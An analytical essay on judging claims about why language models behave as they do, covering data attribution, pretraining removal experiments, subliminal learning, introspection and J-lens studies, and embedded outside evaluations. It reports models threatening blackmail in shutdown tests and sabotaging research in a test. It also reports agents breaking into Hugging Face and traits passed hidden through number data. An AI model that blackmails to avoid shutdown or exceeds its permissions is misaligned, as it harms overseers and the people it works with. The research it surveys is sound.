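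Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched the full pretraining dataset of an 8-billion-parameter model. The dataset had 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers, corrects it with an approximation to H and scales it to length 1. The passage's influence score is the dot product of this gradient and the query's gradient, which is processed the same way. Scaling prevents long passages with large gradients from dominating every ranking. The compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes, but the researchers had to compute them only once for all queries.

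Because retraining was infeasible, Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one more step on each of the ten highest-ranked passages separately and measured how much the probability of the answer rose. The average rise was 2.11 percentage points with TrackStar's passages and 0.83 with those from BM25, a standard keyword search. This is strong evidence that TrackStar finds passages the finished model is sensitive to, but only indirect evidence of what those passages contributed during pretraining, for the reasons Wei and colleagues give.

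BM25 was much better at finding passages that stated the fact. At least one of its top ten passages stated it for 84.5 percent of queries, compared with 51.5 percent for TrackStar. Some of TrackStar's choices suggest that the model was guessing. For the correct answer that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a political scientist in California. The model may have associated the first name with Ethiopia. Other choices looked like noise, such as a podcast about comics for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

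### Checking influence by filtering the data

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on pretraining by training one model on a full dataset and another on the same dataset with certain sentences removed, such as those containing a particular grammatical construction. For test sentences that only the full model handled correctly, they checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly.

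The results depended heavily on what the model had learned. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 percent of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the same construction. For reflexives such as "himself", the best attribution method reached only 30 percent, while BM25, a keyword search, reached 100 percent by matching the word. For facts, the best figures were 35 percent on one dataset and 26 percent on Wikipedia. K-FAC did best on grammar, TrackStar did best on facts, and gradient similarity was the weakest overall.

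A low figure does not always mean the method failed. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66 percent of the sentences ranked highest for a fact mentioned only one of the fact's two names, such as "Paris" without "France". These sentences may still affect the answer by making "Paris" more likely in general.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to remove a fact. The full Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the facts the data supported well. The researchers removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both names, and sentences that mentioned only one if that name was fairly rare. The filtered model still got about 400 of the 660 right. It may have guessed some of them or learned them from sentences the filter missed. The models trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, with one seed per comparison, so chance may also account for some of the differences.

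### The duplicate problem in practice

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so the model could learn them only from the fine-tuning documents. They varied the number of differently worded documents containing each fact from 1 to 50. For a fact with N documents, they measured what share of those documents an attribution method ranked in its top N.

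As N rose from 1 to 50, this share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC. Low scores for these documents might be correct under the definition of influence, since removing one of 50 would probably change little. But someone who used the ranking to find the source of a fact would miss most of these documents.

Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to the loss function. If the model gives a token probability p, the gradient of the ordinary loss contains a factor of 1 − p. When p is 0.99, that factor is 0.01, so the words that state a well-learned fact add almost nothing to the document's score. They removed the factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact, these changes raised the share of correct documents found by gradient similarity from 0.01 to 1.00.

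They also ran a test that does detect joint causes. For an existing set of facts, they removed all the highest-ranked documents together, retrained the model with eight seeds and measured how far its accuracy fell. When they removed the most documents, accuracy fell by 30 percent with the standard version of EK-FAC and by 46 percent with both changes, so the new ranking had found more of the documents the model relied on. For TRAK, removing the factor alone increased the fall from 8 to 40 percent.

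Differences this large let a developer choose the method that best suits its case. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a bad-faith actor could pick an attribution method to support a claim about data after other methods gave negative results. A published list of influential documents is therefore weak evidence unless it comes with results from other methods or a retraining test in which removing those documents changed the behavior more than removing the same number of random ones.

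## Verifying claims that a behavior comes from a kind of data

Developers who explain an odd behavior usually attribute it to a kind of data, such as science fiction, rather than to particular documents. This makes the claim easier to test in one way, because a researcher can remove every document of that kind at once, whereas influence estimates for single examples can miss a cause that many documents share. But it is hard to decide which documents belong to that kind, and a filter that is too broad also removes other possible causes.

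A convincing case has to meet four requirements:

| Requirement | Evidence | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The data were in the training run | A search of the training data | Full-run access |
| Changing the data changes the behavior | Training runs that differ only in those data | Retraining |
| Rival causes don't explain the change | Control runs, such as one that removes an equal amount of other text | Retraining |
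| The test run resembles the real one | A similar model, data mixture, sequence of training stages and measure of behavior | Detailed knowledge of the real run |

Suppose a developer says that its model gives curt replies because a tenth of its training data were forum posts. The model is curt 30 percent of the time, and a new model trained without the posts is curt 18 percent of the time. Some of this difference may come from simply having less data. If removing a tenth of the other text lowers the rate only to 27 percent, about 9 of the 12 points are specific to forum posts. The developer would also need to train each version with several random seeds to rule out chance.

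If adding forum posts to the training data makes a model curt, then forum posts can cause curtness. But to find out whether a particular model trained on forum posts would have been less curt without them, the developer has to remove the posts and retrain it.

### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1, OpenAI noticed that its models were mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward used in reinforcement learning for "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could select. According to OpenAI, the reward favored answers that mentioned creatures, so the model produced more such answers. OpenAI then used some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit. This claim is about a reward as well as the data it helped to produce, but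 the same four requirements apply.

Responses from ChatGPT's Nerdy personality made up 2.5 percent of all its responses but contained 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response in other styles. This is only a correlation. The personality's system prompt asked for playful language, and people who chose the personality may also have asked about different subjects.

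OpenAI next used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The Nerdy reward scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets. Holding the task constant makes this better evidence, but it is still correlational, because answers that mention goblins may be more playful in other ways too. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the same answers again would isolate the word's effect.

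OpenAI also had to explain why goblins appeared in other styles. It tracked mentions during training and found that they grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. For example, the rate might have risen from 1 to 3 percent with the prompt and from 0.01 to 0.03 percent without it. One would expect this parallel growth if the habit had spread from the Nerdy training, but also if some other part of training had favored goblins in every style.

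The Nerdy prompt can't be the whole cause, because GPT-5.5 mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never launched GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI also searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", which meets the requirement that the model was trained on such data.

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but it doesn't report comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without each change. Fewer mentions of goblins in a later model would not confirm the explanation either, since filtering out the words would probably reduce the habit whatever had started it. The explanation is still fairly convincing, because the evidence comes from the real training runs and includes a reward that favored creature words.

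Outsiders can repeat very little of this. They can test the effect of the published part of the Nerdy prompt by giving it to a model and counting the creatures in its replies. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes Codex's instruction to avoid irrelevant creatures, and outsiders can run Codex without that instruction by using a command that OpenAI published. This shows whether GPT-5.5 has the habit, but not where the habit came from. The traffic shares, reward scores, training curves and data search all require OpenAI's internal records.

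### Blackmail in Anthropic's tests

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave models access to the email of a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 percent of runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). Gemini 2.5 Flash did so equally often, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 percent of runs.

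Anthropic published an explanation in May 2026, but some accounts of it made stronger claims than others. Anthropic's public report, *Teaching Claude why*, considers whether post-training had encouraged the behavior or had failed to discourage something already in the pretrained model. It concludes that the second was "largely responsible". The longer technical post, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), adds that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. On X, Anthropic went further and said the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) then described the misbehavior as "primarily the result"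 of training on such text.

The finding about the pretrained model has some experimental support. Anthropic ran a smaller version of its post-training, focused on alignment data, on a Haiku-class model. The rate of misbehavior fell slightly and then leveled off. If this training had encouraged blackmail, the rate should have risen.

Kutasov and colleagues also considered whether other training, such as training for capabilities, had caused the problem. They rejected this explanation partly because models continued to improve during reinforcement learning. But they had chosen training tasks that target harmlessness, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of other tasks, such as coding.

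In another experiment, the researchers changed the AI's name in a test about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude. This suggests that safety training had attached good behavior partly to the Claude character, and that the model otherwise relied on different expectations. The result doesn't show which texts those expectations came from. Outsiders could repeat this test with text-only access, as long as the model remains available.

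Pretraining data include stories about evil AI, but also thrillers and news reports about people who blackmail one another, and threatening to expose an affair is a familiar plot. Separating these causes would require pretraining a model on the human stories but not the AI ones, and Anthropic reports no such experiment.

### Why a successful remedy doesn't identify the cause

Anthropic trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, and on fictional stories about admirable AIs. With this data added, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the documents weren't about blackmail.

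This result would look the same whether or not stories about evil AI had caused the blackmail. To see why, convert each rate p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so that separate influences can simply add up. A rate of 65 percent is 0.62 and a rate of 19 percent is −1.45, so the added documents contributed −2.07. Here are two invented models that both fit these figures:

| | Evil-AI stories matter | Evil-AI stories don't matter |
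|---|---|---|
| Contribution of evil-AI stories | +2.62 | 0 |
| Contribution of everything else | −2.00 | +0.62 |
| Original blackmail rate | 65% | 65% |
| Rate after adding positive documents | 19% | 19% |
| Rate after removing evil-AI stories instead | 12% | 65% |

Only the removal experiment in the last row can tell the two models apart.

Other results in the technical post strengthen this objection, because several different additions also reduced misbehavior. Training on examples in which the model resisted similar temptations lowered the average rate of misbehavior across three tests from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples included more reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A dataset in which the model advised users about their own dilemmas worked just as well with far less text. If a successful remedy showed what caused the misbehavior, there would be as much reason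 to blame a shortage of advice transcripts as to blame science fiction.

It is also uncertain which part of the added text mattered. In the first story experiment, the comparison model received no extra document training, so the difference could come partly from further training on any kind of text. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know what the stories need to contain, and suggest that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

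A perfect score on the blackmail test also doesn't show that the underlying cause is gone. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly, but Anthropic later found concerning behaviors in other simulated deployments.

### Pretraining with and without text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the removal experiment missing from Anthropic's account, though on much smaller models. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other. Each run took about 20,000 H100 hours, or $40,000 at two dollars an hour.

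The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. They wrote synthetic documents for some scenarios but held out others to see whether the effects generalized. The base models chose the misaligned action this often:

| Training data | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
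| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second row is direct evidence that text about AI made these models choose misaligned actions more often. The researchers replaced the removed documents with repeats of other text, so the amount of training doesn't explain the difference. However, the filter flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data and removed AI discussion in general, not just hostile portrayals, so the experiment can't show how much evil-AI stories contributed by themselves.

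The unfiltered model's baseline of 45 percent is also hard to interpret, because a model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time. So would a model that always picked the first option, since the researchers asked each question with the options in both orders. The unfiltered model had the strongest preference for one position, so some of its misaligned choices may reflect that preference instead of a tendency towards misalignment.

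Adding negative documents late in training gave clearer results. When the researchers added them only in midtraining, the misaligned rate was 67 percent on the matching scenarios and 60 percent on the held-out ones. When they added them in a short final stage, the rates were 74 and 68 percent. These rates are too far above 50 percent to be the result of guessing, so documents about misaligned AI can cause misaligned choices.

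The experiment also directly tests the argument about remedies. Adding positive documents to the filtered data lowered the rate on matching scenarios from 31 to 4 percent, even though those models had seen very little natural discussion of AI. This is a reduction of 2.3 in log-odds, compared with 2.1 for the unfiltered models. The positive documents therefore worked about equally well whether or not the data contained the usual negative text to counteract.

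Post-training made the results less consistent. Without a system prompt, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 35 percent of the time and the filtered one 31 percent. The model trained on extra negative documents throughout chose it 27 percent of the time, less than either. But the models trained on those documents late remained worse than the baseline, at about 45 percent. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target, but they haven't established this.

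These results don't transfer easily to Claude. The models chose between two written options instead of acting through email, and their post-training included no reinforcement learning. The researchers could run only one seed per condition. Positive fiction also did much worse than documents about specific dilemmas, whereas Anthropic found that stories unrelated to its tests helped. Tice and colleagues suggest that the dilemma documents may have worked because they resembled the test questions, or that the models were too small to generalize from fiction.

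### Removing a kind of knowledge

Removal experiments can be more conclusive for specialized knowledge than for general tendencies, because a model can learn specialized knowledge from fewer kinds of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on what remained. Their stronger filter removed the 8.4 percent of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a list. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so those with filtered data went through some of the remaining text more than once.

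On questions where the models had to judge each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance, but their scores on unrelated subjects stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the removed text was the source of the knowledge, since a generally weaker model would also have done worse on those subjects.

A low score might also mean that a model has the knowledge but doesn't reveal it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. The filtered models resisted relearning much better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. One of these safeguards, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's activations on dangerous subjects. Models with circuit breaking scored about the same as filtered models on ordinary questions, but further training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid the safeguard.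 The same training had no effect on the filtered models' scores for dangerous knowledge. Someone with text-only access might therefore have mistaken suppressed knowledge for missing knowledge.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt. So a claim that a model didn't learn something in training is different from a claim that a product with web search can't provide it.

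In another experiment, the researchers added documents with deliberately false information about biological threats, expecting the models' scores to fall further, but the scores often rose. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit patterns in the questions. The original four-option test was known to have such patterns, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent. A change in data can therefore change a score without changing the knowledge the test is meant to measure.

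This team and Tice's team both released their models and data, so outsiders with modest computing power can repeat the tests and look for differences in features or circuits.

### Data that look unrelated

The filters in these experiments sorted documents by their content, which can miss the cause entirely. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to a related model through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced the effect in open-weight models as follows:

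1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining examples, without telling it about the animal.
4. They asked the student questions such as what its favorite animal was.

A Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its replies before training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. After training, it mentioned them in up to 50.4 percent of replies with Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing, and in up to 97.9 percent with a ChatGPT system prompt in both.

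Someone who read all 10,000 examples would find only numbers, and a search for "wolf" would return nothing. Reading the training data would therefore not reveal the cause, even with full access to it. An investigator would also need to know which model generated the data and what prompt it had. They could then train one student on numbers from the teacher with the wolf prompt and another on numbers from the same teacher without it, and compare the two students.

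Reading the examples can't show which parts of them carry the signal, either. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues, who identified the tokens on which the teacher and student would make different predictions. Leaving those tokens out of the student's training eliminated the effect, but finding them required running both models.

The effect is fragile, at least in open-weight models. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Transfer depended heavily on the size of this addition, called its rank. Preferences for cats transferred best at rank 8 and preferences for eagles at rank 64, while fine-tuning all the weights made the effect disappear. Leaving out the system prompt used in training also weakened the effect. The student that had mentioned wolves in half its replies then did so in only 12.9 percent.

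It is less clear how fragile the effect is in closed models. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service changes the weights, so outsiders can't tell whether LoRA explains those results.

Subliminal learning also suggests that OpenAI's remedy for the goblins may be incomplete. Filtering out examples with creature words leaves in other answers written by the same model, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether those could pass on the habit. Finding out would require fine-tuning a model on them and counting how often its replies mention goblins.

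## Using open models as evidence about closed ones

An outsider who can't examine a closed model can still run an experiment on open-weight models and argue from the results:

1. Several open models have a certain internal structure.
2. The closed model is like them in the respects that produce the structure.
3. So the closed model probably has it too.

Testing more open models supports only the first premise, and each additional model soon adds little. Suppose an investigator finds the structure in all five open models tested and had no idea beforehand how common it was. Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of (5 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 86 percent, that the next model of the same kind has it. Suppose also that the closed model has a 60 percent chance of being of the same kind, and that only 30 percent of other models have the structure. The overall chance that the closed model has it is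 0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.3, or about 63 percent. Finding the structure in ten more open models would raise this only to 68 percent, because most of the remaining doubt is about whether the closed model is of the same kind.

The formula also treats the open models as independent cases. Many have similar designs and learned from much of the same web text, so five models may provide little more evidence than two or three.

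### Differences that outsiders can't see

Size, architecture, training data and post-training can each determine what forms inside a model. For example, OLMo 2 7B learned to retrieve labels by class but the 1B model did not, and a single reward apparently gave OpenAI's models a habit of mentioning goblins. Developers of closed models disclose little about any of these factors.

How well evidence from open models applies to a closed one depends on the claim. A method that works on several open models will probably work on a similar closed one. A claim that some structure is common in transformers can also carry over. For example, induction heads formed in multi-layer models across a wide range of sizes, so a larger transformer of ordinary design probably has them. But a claim that a particular feature in Claude drives a particular behavior is about one set of weights. Open replications of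 attribution graphs show that other people can use the method, but they provide almost no evidence about whether "Texas" features lead to "Austin" in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to use an open-weight model whenever they can. This is good advice for questions about language models in general. For a question about Claude, following it means studying a different model and then arguing that the answer also applies to Claude.

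### Planted concepts and introspection

In October 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic published experiments on whether Claude can detect changes to its own activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how he told the model that someone might have injected a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it noticed one. In some trials he added a direction for a concept to the activations, and in control trials he added nothing. Claude sometimes recognized the injection and named the concept, such as "all caps". It did so immediately, before it could have inferred the injection from its own writing about the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time, with almost no false alarms.

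Outsiders can't inject anything into Claude's activations, so they tried the injection experiment on open-weight models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduced the core result in Qwen-32B with a stricter procedure that applied steering only while the model processed the first turn of the conversation. Llama-70B also detected injections, but a document explaining introspection improved Qwen's accuracy and lowered Llama's from 75.2 to 37.9 percent. These results give no good reason to choose one model over the other as a guide to how the document would affect Claude.

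*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested injections of 821 concepts in a Qwen model and a Llama model. Both models often detected an injection. The injections did not make them as likely to accept false statements as to report an injection, so the reports did not come only from a greater tendency to say yes. But the models often named the wrong concept, and apples were a common guess.

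These replications are good evidence that detecting an injected concept is not peculiar to Claude or to Anthropic's code. They are weaker evidence about how Claude identifies the concept, and they make more plausible a rival explanation in which a model detects only that something is unusual and then guesses the concept. The guess could still be right fairly often, because the injected direction may make words related to the concept more likely. Testing this on Claude would require Anthropic to publish the wrong guesses or run further experiments.

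### The global workspace claim

Global workspace theory holds that the brain has many specialized processes and a small shared store whose contents all of them can use. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues claimed in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) that language models have something similar, a small set of representations that a model can report, hold in mind and reason with. Most of their results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they checked the main ones on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

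Their tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes, which here gives how much each number in the final vector changes when a number in the vector at layer ℓ changes slightly. The researchers averaged it over a thousand prompts and over each position's effects on itself and later positions:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

W is the output matrix, and norm is the model's usual rescaling. An older method, the logit lens, omits J and applies the output step directly to h. Suppose h has two coordinates, the rows of W are (1, 0) for "Paris" and (0, 1) for "Rome", and the later layers swap the coordinates on average. For h = (3, 1), the logit lens ranks "Paris" first. The J-lens converts h to (1, 3) and ranks "Rome" first, which is the word this activation tends to produce.

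The method also gives each token its own direction at each layer, which researchers can use to steer the model. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "Soccer" direction for "Rugby", Claude named rugby as the sport it had thought of. They then split the activation patterns for various concepts into a part built from at most 16 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5 percent.

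The effect was also selective. When Claude read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", it answered that the passage was in French but continued it in Spanish. This selectivity matters to the claim because it distinguishes a workspace from directions that push the model towards certain words in every task.

### Replications on open weights

Anthropic shared an early draft with Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. He and two colleagues repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, and he describes the results in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026):

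| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping a concept to change what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Telling the model to hold a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Multilingual and typo tests | Replicated |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step |
| Poetry and arithmetic | Failed |

The result for two-step questions is ambiguous. If a model finds the capital of the country that makes champagne by first identifying France, then replacing the "France" direction should change its answer. But this might work only because the "France" direction resembles the "Paris" direction, and Qwen's results fit that explanation. In Claude, swapping the intermediate step worked better in the relevant layers, which is evidence against that explanation. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy, and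 says the failures on poetry and arithmetic may come from experimenter error or a weaker model. He accepts the core claims but thinks some details may not generalize between models.

His explanations are reasonable, but they make a failure weaker evidence than a success. Suppose the arithmetic test would work on Qwen 40 percent of the time if the claim about Claude were true and 20 percent if it were false. If the claim started at even odds, a success would raise its probability to 67 percent, and a failure would lower it only to 43 percent.

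*JLence*, an informal code repository based on a blog post about the method, tests six findings on four Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. It reproduced all of them except selectivity. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" also made the models continue in French, and swapping "France" for "China" in Gemma 2 9B also changed the model's answer for the capital of Germany to Beijing. Removing the main J-lens directions from Gemma 2 9B reduced its score on multi-step reasoning by 35.6 percent, compared with 31.8 percent for removing random directions.

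This is the most serious failure, because selectivity is central to the claim. But the open models are probably much smaller than Claude, and the removal test on Gemma used 40 fixed directions, while Gurnee and colleagues chose directions for each activation. The small models may lack a selective workspace, or the simpler test may have missed one.

A forum post by a self-described beginner, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports that the logit lens beat the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This is evidence against the idea that the J-lens is better than the logit lens on every transformer. It is very weak evidence about Claude, because GPT-2 is tiny and earlier work had found that the logit lens works unusually well on it.

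The J-lens method also works on open models. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides fitted lenses for eight models, and Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* lets readers inspect Qwen's internal processing as it computes how many legs a web-spinning animal has. Nanda's team fitted a lens for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in about an hour, using eight H200 processors and four prompts. But the comparison of 59 and 5 percent for Claude still depends on Anthropic's own measurements.

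More replications won't settle whether "global workspace" is the right name. *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory* reports an objection from the neuroscientist Erik Hoel that Gurnee and colleagues drop most of global workspace theory's requirements and keep those that naturally accompany the ability to report something. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the models share only some of the brain's architectural properties.

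### What an unknown architecture can hide

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) applied the workspace tests to two transformers that reuse the same layers several times. It found workspace-like representations in both, but only after adapting the lens. One of the two, Ouro-2.6B, runs its 48 layers four times. A standard J-lens aimed at the final output showed only punctuation during the first three passes, while lenses aimed at the end of each pass showed meaningful words from the second pass onwards. Someone who didn't know about the loops might have concluded that the first three passes contained no workspace.

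The other model, Huginn-0125, never reported an injected concept in 97 trials, although it could put concepts it had computed itself into words 98 percent of the time. Wang and Reid connect this to training. Ouro, which could report injected concepts, had been trained to produce a readable prediction at the end of every pass, while Huginn's developers trained only its final output. This explanation is tentative because it rests on two models that differ in many ways. If it is right, the result of Lindsey's experiment could depend on a training detail that developers of closed models rarely disclose.

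### How much separately trained models have in common

The argument from open models would be stronger if models generally became more alike as they improved. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarizes it as the claim that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in architecture or learn from images instead of text.

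*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) found that two artifacts distort the evidence for convergence between models. A model's width changes the similarity score expected by chance, and researchers often report the best match among many pairs of layers. Two 30-layer models have 900 such pairs, so if each pair had a 1 percent chance of a misleadingly high score, about nine would have one. After correction, the evidence for convergence in overall geometry largely disappeared, but the similarity in which items are neighbors remained. For example, "wolf" and "fox" may be the closest items to "dog" in two models, even if their distances from "dog" differ.

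Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the trend when researchers apply it to a maximum over layers, so overall convergence remains an open question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the apparent agreement may reflect spurious correlations.

A newer test is more relevant to interpretability because it measures how activations affect output. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared the J-lens directions of 1,456 words in 23 language models from five families. They calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of words in each model, then measured how well these patterns of similarity matched across models. On a scale where unrelated patterns score 0 and proportional ones score 1, the average score rose from 0.50 at the first layer to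 0.78 in late layers. The models' output matrices alone scored 0.64, so much of the agreement may come from them. Agreement stopped rising with model size at about a billion parameters, so differences in size are less of a concern for this kind of structure, at least up to 32 billion parameters, the size of the largest model tested.

They also transferred directions between models using a rotation fitted on 6,000 words. Steering with 300 other words through this rotation worked 92 percent as well as with the best unrestricted linear map. In one example, they took the difference between "elephant" and "dog" from Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model, and rotated it into a Qwen model that processes images. The Qwen model then identified a dog in a photo as an elephant.

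An outsider can't use this to transfer a direction into Claude, because fitting the rotation requires J-lens directions from both models. The comparison also included only open models. Even models with similar arrangements of word directions may use those directions differently. Gurnee and colleagues found that after post-training, the assistant's reactions to a message, such as safety concerns, appeared in the J-space while the model was still processing the message. An open model with different post-training might have the same word directions without those reactions.

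### An open model from the same developer

Google releases the open-weight Gemma models alongside its closed Gemini models, and OpenAI has released gpt-oss. An open model probably shares more of its data, code and post-training methods with its developer's closed models than a competitor's model does. But the developer may have made it much smaller, filtered its data differently or post-trained it separately.

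Gemma 3 was the one notable outlier in Murphy and Brostow's comparison of language models. Outsiders can't tell whether Gemini shares whatever makes Gemma unusual. If it does, Gemma is a much better guide to Gemini than Llama or Qwen is. If the cause is specific to Gemma, another developer's model might be the better guide.

Outside researchers can compare Gemma's replies with Gemini's. If both models made the same rare mistakes in long sums, for instance, that would be some evidence that they add in the same way, although shared training data could also explain it. Google has the weights of both models, so it could compare them more directly and publish a similarity score without releasing Gemini. A high score would be evidence only about the structures it measures. It would support inferring Gemini's word directions from Gemma's, but not concluding that Gemini lacks a hidden objective because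 nobody found one in Gemma.

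## Examinations of closed models inside the laboratories

Outsiders who want evidence about a closed model, rather than an open substitute, need its developer's cooperation. Until recently, developers mostly had outsiders test a nearly finished model through an interface. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from contracts that required such testers to submit publications for OpenAI's written approval and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under similar conditions in June 2026. METR could query the model through an API and read the raw chain of thought, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post about the evaluation.

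Pressure for closer access grew after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

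### The agreements of November 2026

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work inside the company. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes much of what OpenAI and the assessors published about the terms:

| Assessor | Subject | Announced access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, monitoring records | Two public reports, with redactions |
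| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Replies from checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records | Findings, with redactions |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents | A report on released models only, with redactions |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

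Six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that they will see relevant code and records of reinforcement learning, including the model's reasoning and rewards, and can send queries to intermediate checkpoints. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access starting in early December, followed by a fuller assessment in early 2027. OpenAI covers the computing costs but does not pay Transluce.

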